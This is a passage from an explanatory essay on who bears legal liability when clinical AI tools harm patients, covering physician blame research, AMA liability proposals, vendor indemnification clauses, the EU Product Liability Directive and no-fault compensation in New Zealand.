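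Research on how people assign blame gives this idea some support. Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted in Bettelheim's article on the mock-juror results, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

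The Alabama case is weaker support for Elish's idea than it first appears. The licence did make the doctors responsible for medical decisions, but they also had a good deal of control. They could have kept Sampson out of a programme designed for older people, or ordered a full ultrasound of his heart because of his father's death. If a jury eventually blamed them, it would be blaming people who could have prevented the harm. The idea applies better to a radiologist who has 30 seconds to approve a finding and no way to see what produced it.

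Patients sometimes sue the insurer rather than a physician, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit did. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The law in general may be moving that way, but medicine still has few precedents.

Newer AI could also make the Alabama court's reasoning harder to apply. HeartWise's software compared measurements with fixed rules, so the court could say that interpretation was the doctors' job. A system that diagnoses disease from a scan does the interpretation itself. A clause that gives physicians the final say should count for less there, especially if the hospital never gave them time to exercise that authority.

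### What the American Medical Association proposes

In 2025 the AMA asked the federal government to apportion liability for AI appropriately and to limit physicians' share of it. Its issue brief of late October 2026 sets out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA thinks it unfair to make physicians the last barrier against harm from tools that other people largely design and install. Elish makes a similar argument.

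*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses. If a court orders a developer to pay a patient $1 million, the hospital that bought the software may have to reimburse the developer. The patient receives the same amount, but the developer has less financial reason to correct the weight that caused the injury. The AMA is right to object, since a physician or small hospital usually can't correct that weight themselves.

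On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further, seeking protection both for physicians who decline an AI recommendation and for those who choose not to use an AI tool at all, according to NewsBreak. If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim's article on the liability shield says hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required physicians to use the product. AI companies would also have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

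The last two demands would help patients as well as physicians. A judgment against a start-up is worth little if the company has no money or insurance, and performance data would let jurors see the error rates that changed people's minds in Bernstein's experiment. It is also sensible to hold an organisation liable for a tool it imposes, because it chose the tool and could have tested it first.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how clinical AI systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

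Even if a physician is not sued, a state medical board can discipline them or take away their licence, and a law barring lawsuits against physicians would not necessarily prevent this. On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a report from a joint forum on oversight, liability and workforce preparation (cfelixcpa, 2026, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*).

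### The case against shielding physicians

A physician who uses a tool as intended and reasonably relies on it is not negligent under existing law. A liability shield would spare that physician the expense and distress of a lawsuit, but it would do more to change the legal position of physicians who relied on the tool carelessly. Supporters could answer that juries sometimes blame careful physicians, as the mock-juror experiments suggest. Telling jurors the AI's error rate might prevent much of that misplaced blame without taking away anyone's right to sue.

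Patients could lose most when a physician rejects correct advice from an AI. Suppose an AI system flags a brain bleed, the radiologist dismisses the alarm without looking at the scan again, and the patient is left disabled. The software worked, so the patient has no defective-product claim against its maker. If the law also protects the radiologist for declining the recommendation, the patient may have nobody to sue.

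A narrower law could avoid this by establishing that declining an AI recommendation is not negligent in itself, while leaving patients free to argue that the decision was careless for other reasons. A radiologist would have a strong defence if they had re-examined the scan and recorded why the shadow looked harmless, but not if they had never looked.

A rule that moves liability from the physician to the vendor could leave some patients harmed by wrong advice with a claim they can't afford to pursue. Lawyers for injured patients in the United States usually work for a share of the award. In an invented example, a patient's injuries are worth $300,000, the lawyer would receive a third, and the chance of winning is 40%, so the lawyer can expect $40,000 on average. That might justify a negligence claim against the physician that needs $25,000 of medical testimony, but not a product claim against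 the vendor that needs $150,000 of testimony from software experts.

The AMA's positions are also in tension. In August it said that exercising clinical judgment is an enduring responsibility of physicians. If physicians insist on the power to override the AI, they should expect to answer for overriding it carelessly. A speaker on an AMA panel, quoted by Medical Economics, said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and also called for developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do. Making physicians responsible for outcomes and developers responsible for disclosure is easier to defend than either blaming physicians for everything or excusing them in advance.

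### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue the maker of an AI tool. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cognizant notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices, apps or patient support programmes count as manufacturers under the directive.

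A patient will have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts will be able to order the maker to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if it refuses. They will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. This could help a patient injured by a large, opaque model.

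Makers will not be able to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. Their liability to the patient also will not shrink because someone else, such as a physician, contributed to the injury, though they may be able to recover part of the money from that person afterwards. A developer in HeartWise's position could still argue that its product was not defective, but a clause giving doctors the final decision would not by itself defeat the patient's claim.

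The directive does not help a patient whose physician rejected correct advice from the AI, because the product was not defective. National negligence law covers those cases. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It is unclear whether the Act covers software that a hospital downloads or uses online. A patient who claims for negligence has to prove it, but NHS hospitals pay for the negligence of their own staff, so compensation does not depend on whether an individual doctor can afford it.

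New Zealand has largely removed the need to prove who was at fault. Since the 1970s a public scheme has paid for injuries from accidents, and it now covers injuries caused by medical treatment whether or not anyone was at fault. In return, people generally cannot sue for compensation over the same injury. Under a scheme like this, a patient would have to show that treatment, or a failure to treat, caused the injury, but not whether the mistake came from the physician, the hospital or the software. The payments can be lower than a successful lawsuit would bring, and developers would have less to fear from selling a bad product unless the scheme could recover its costs from them.
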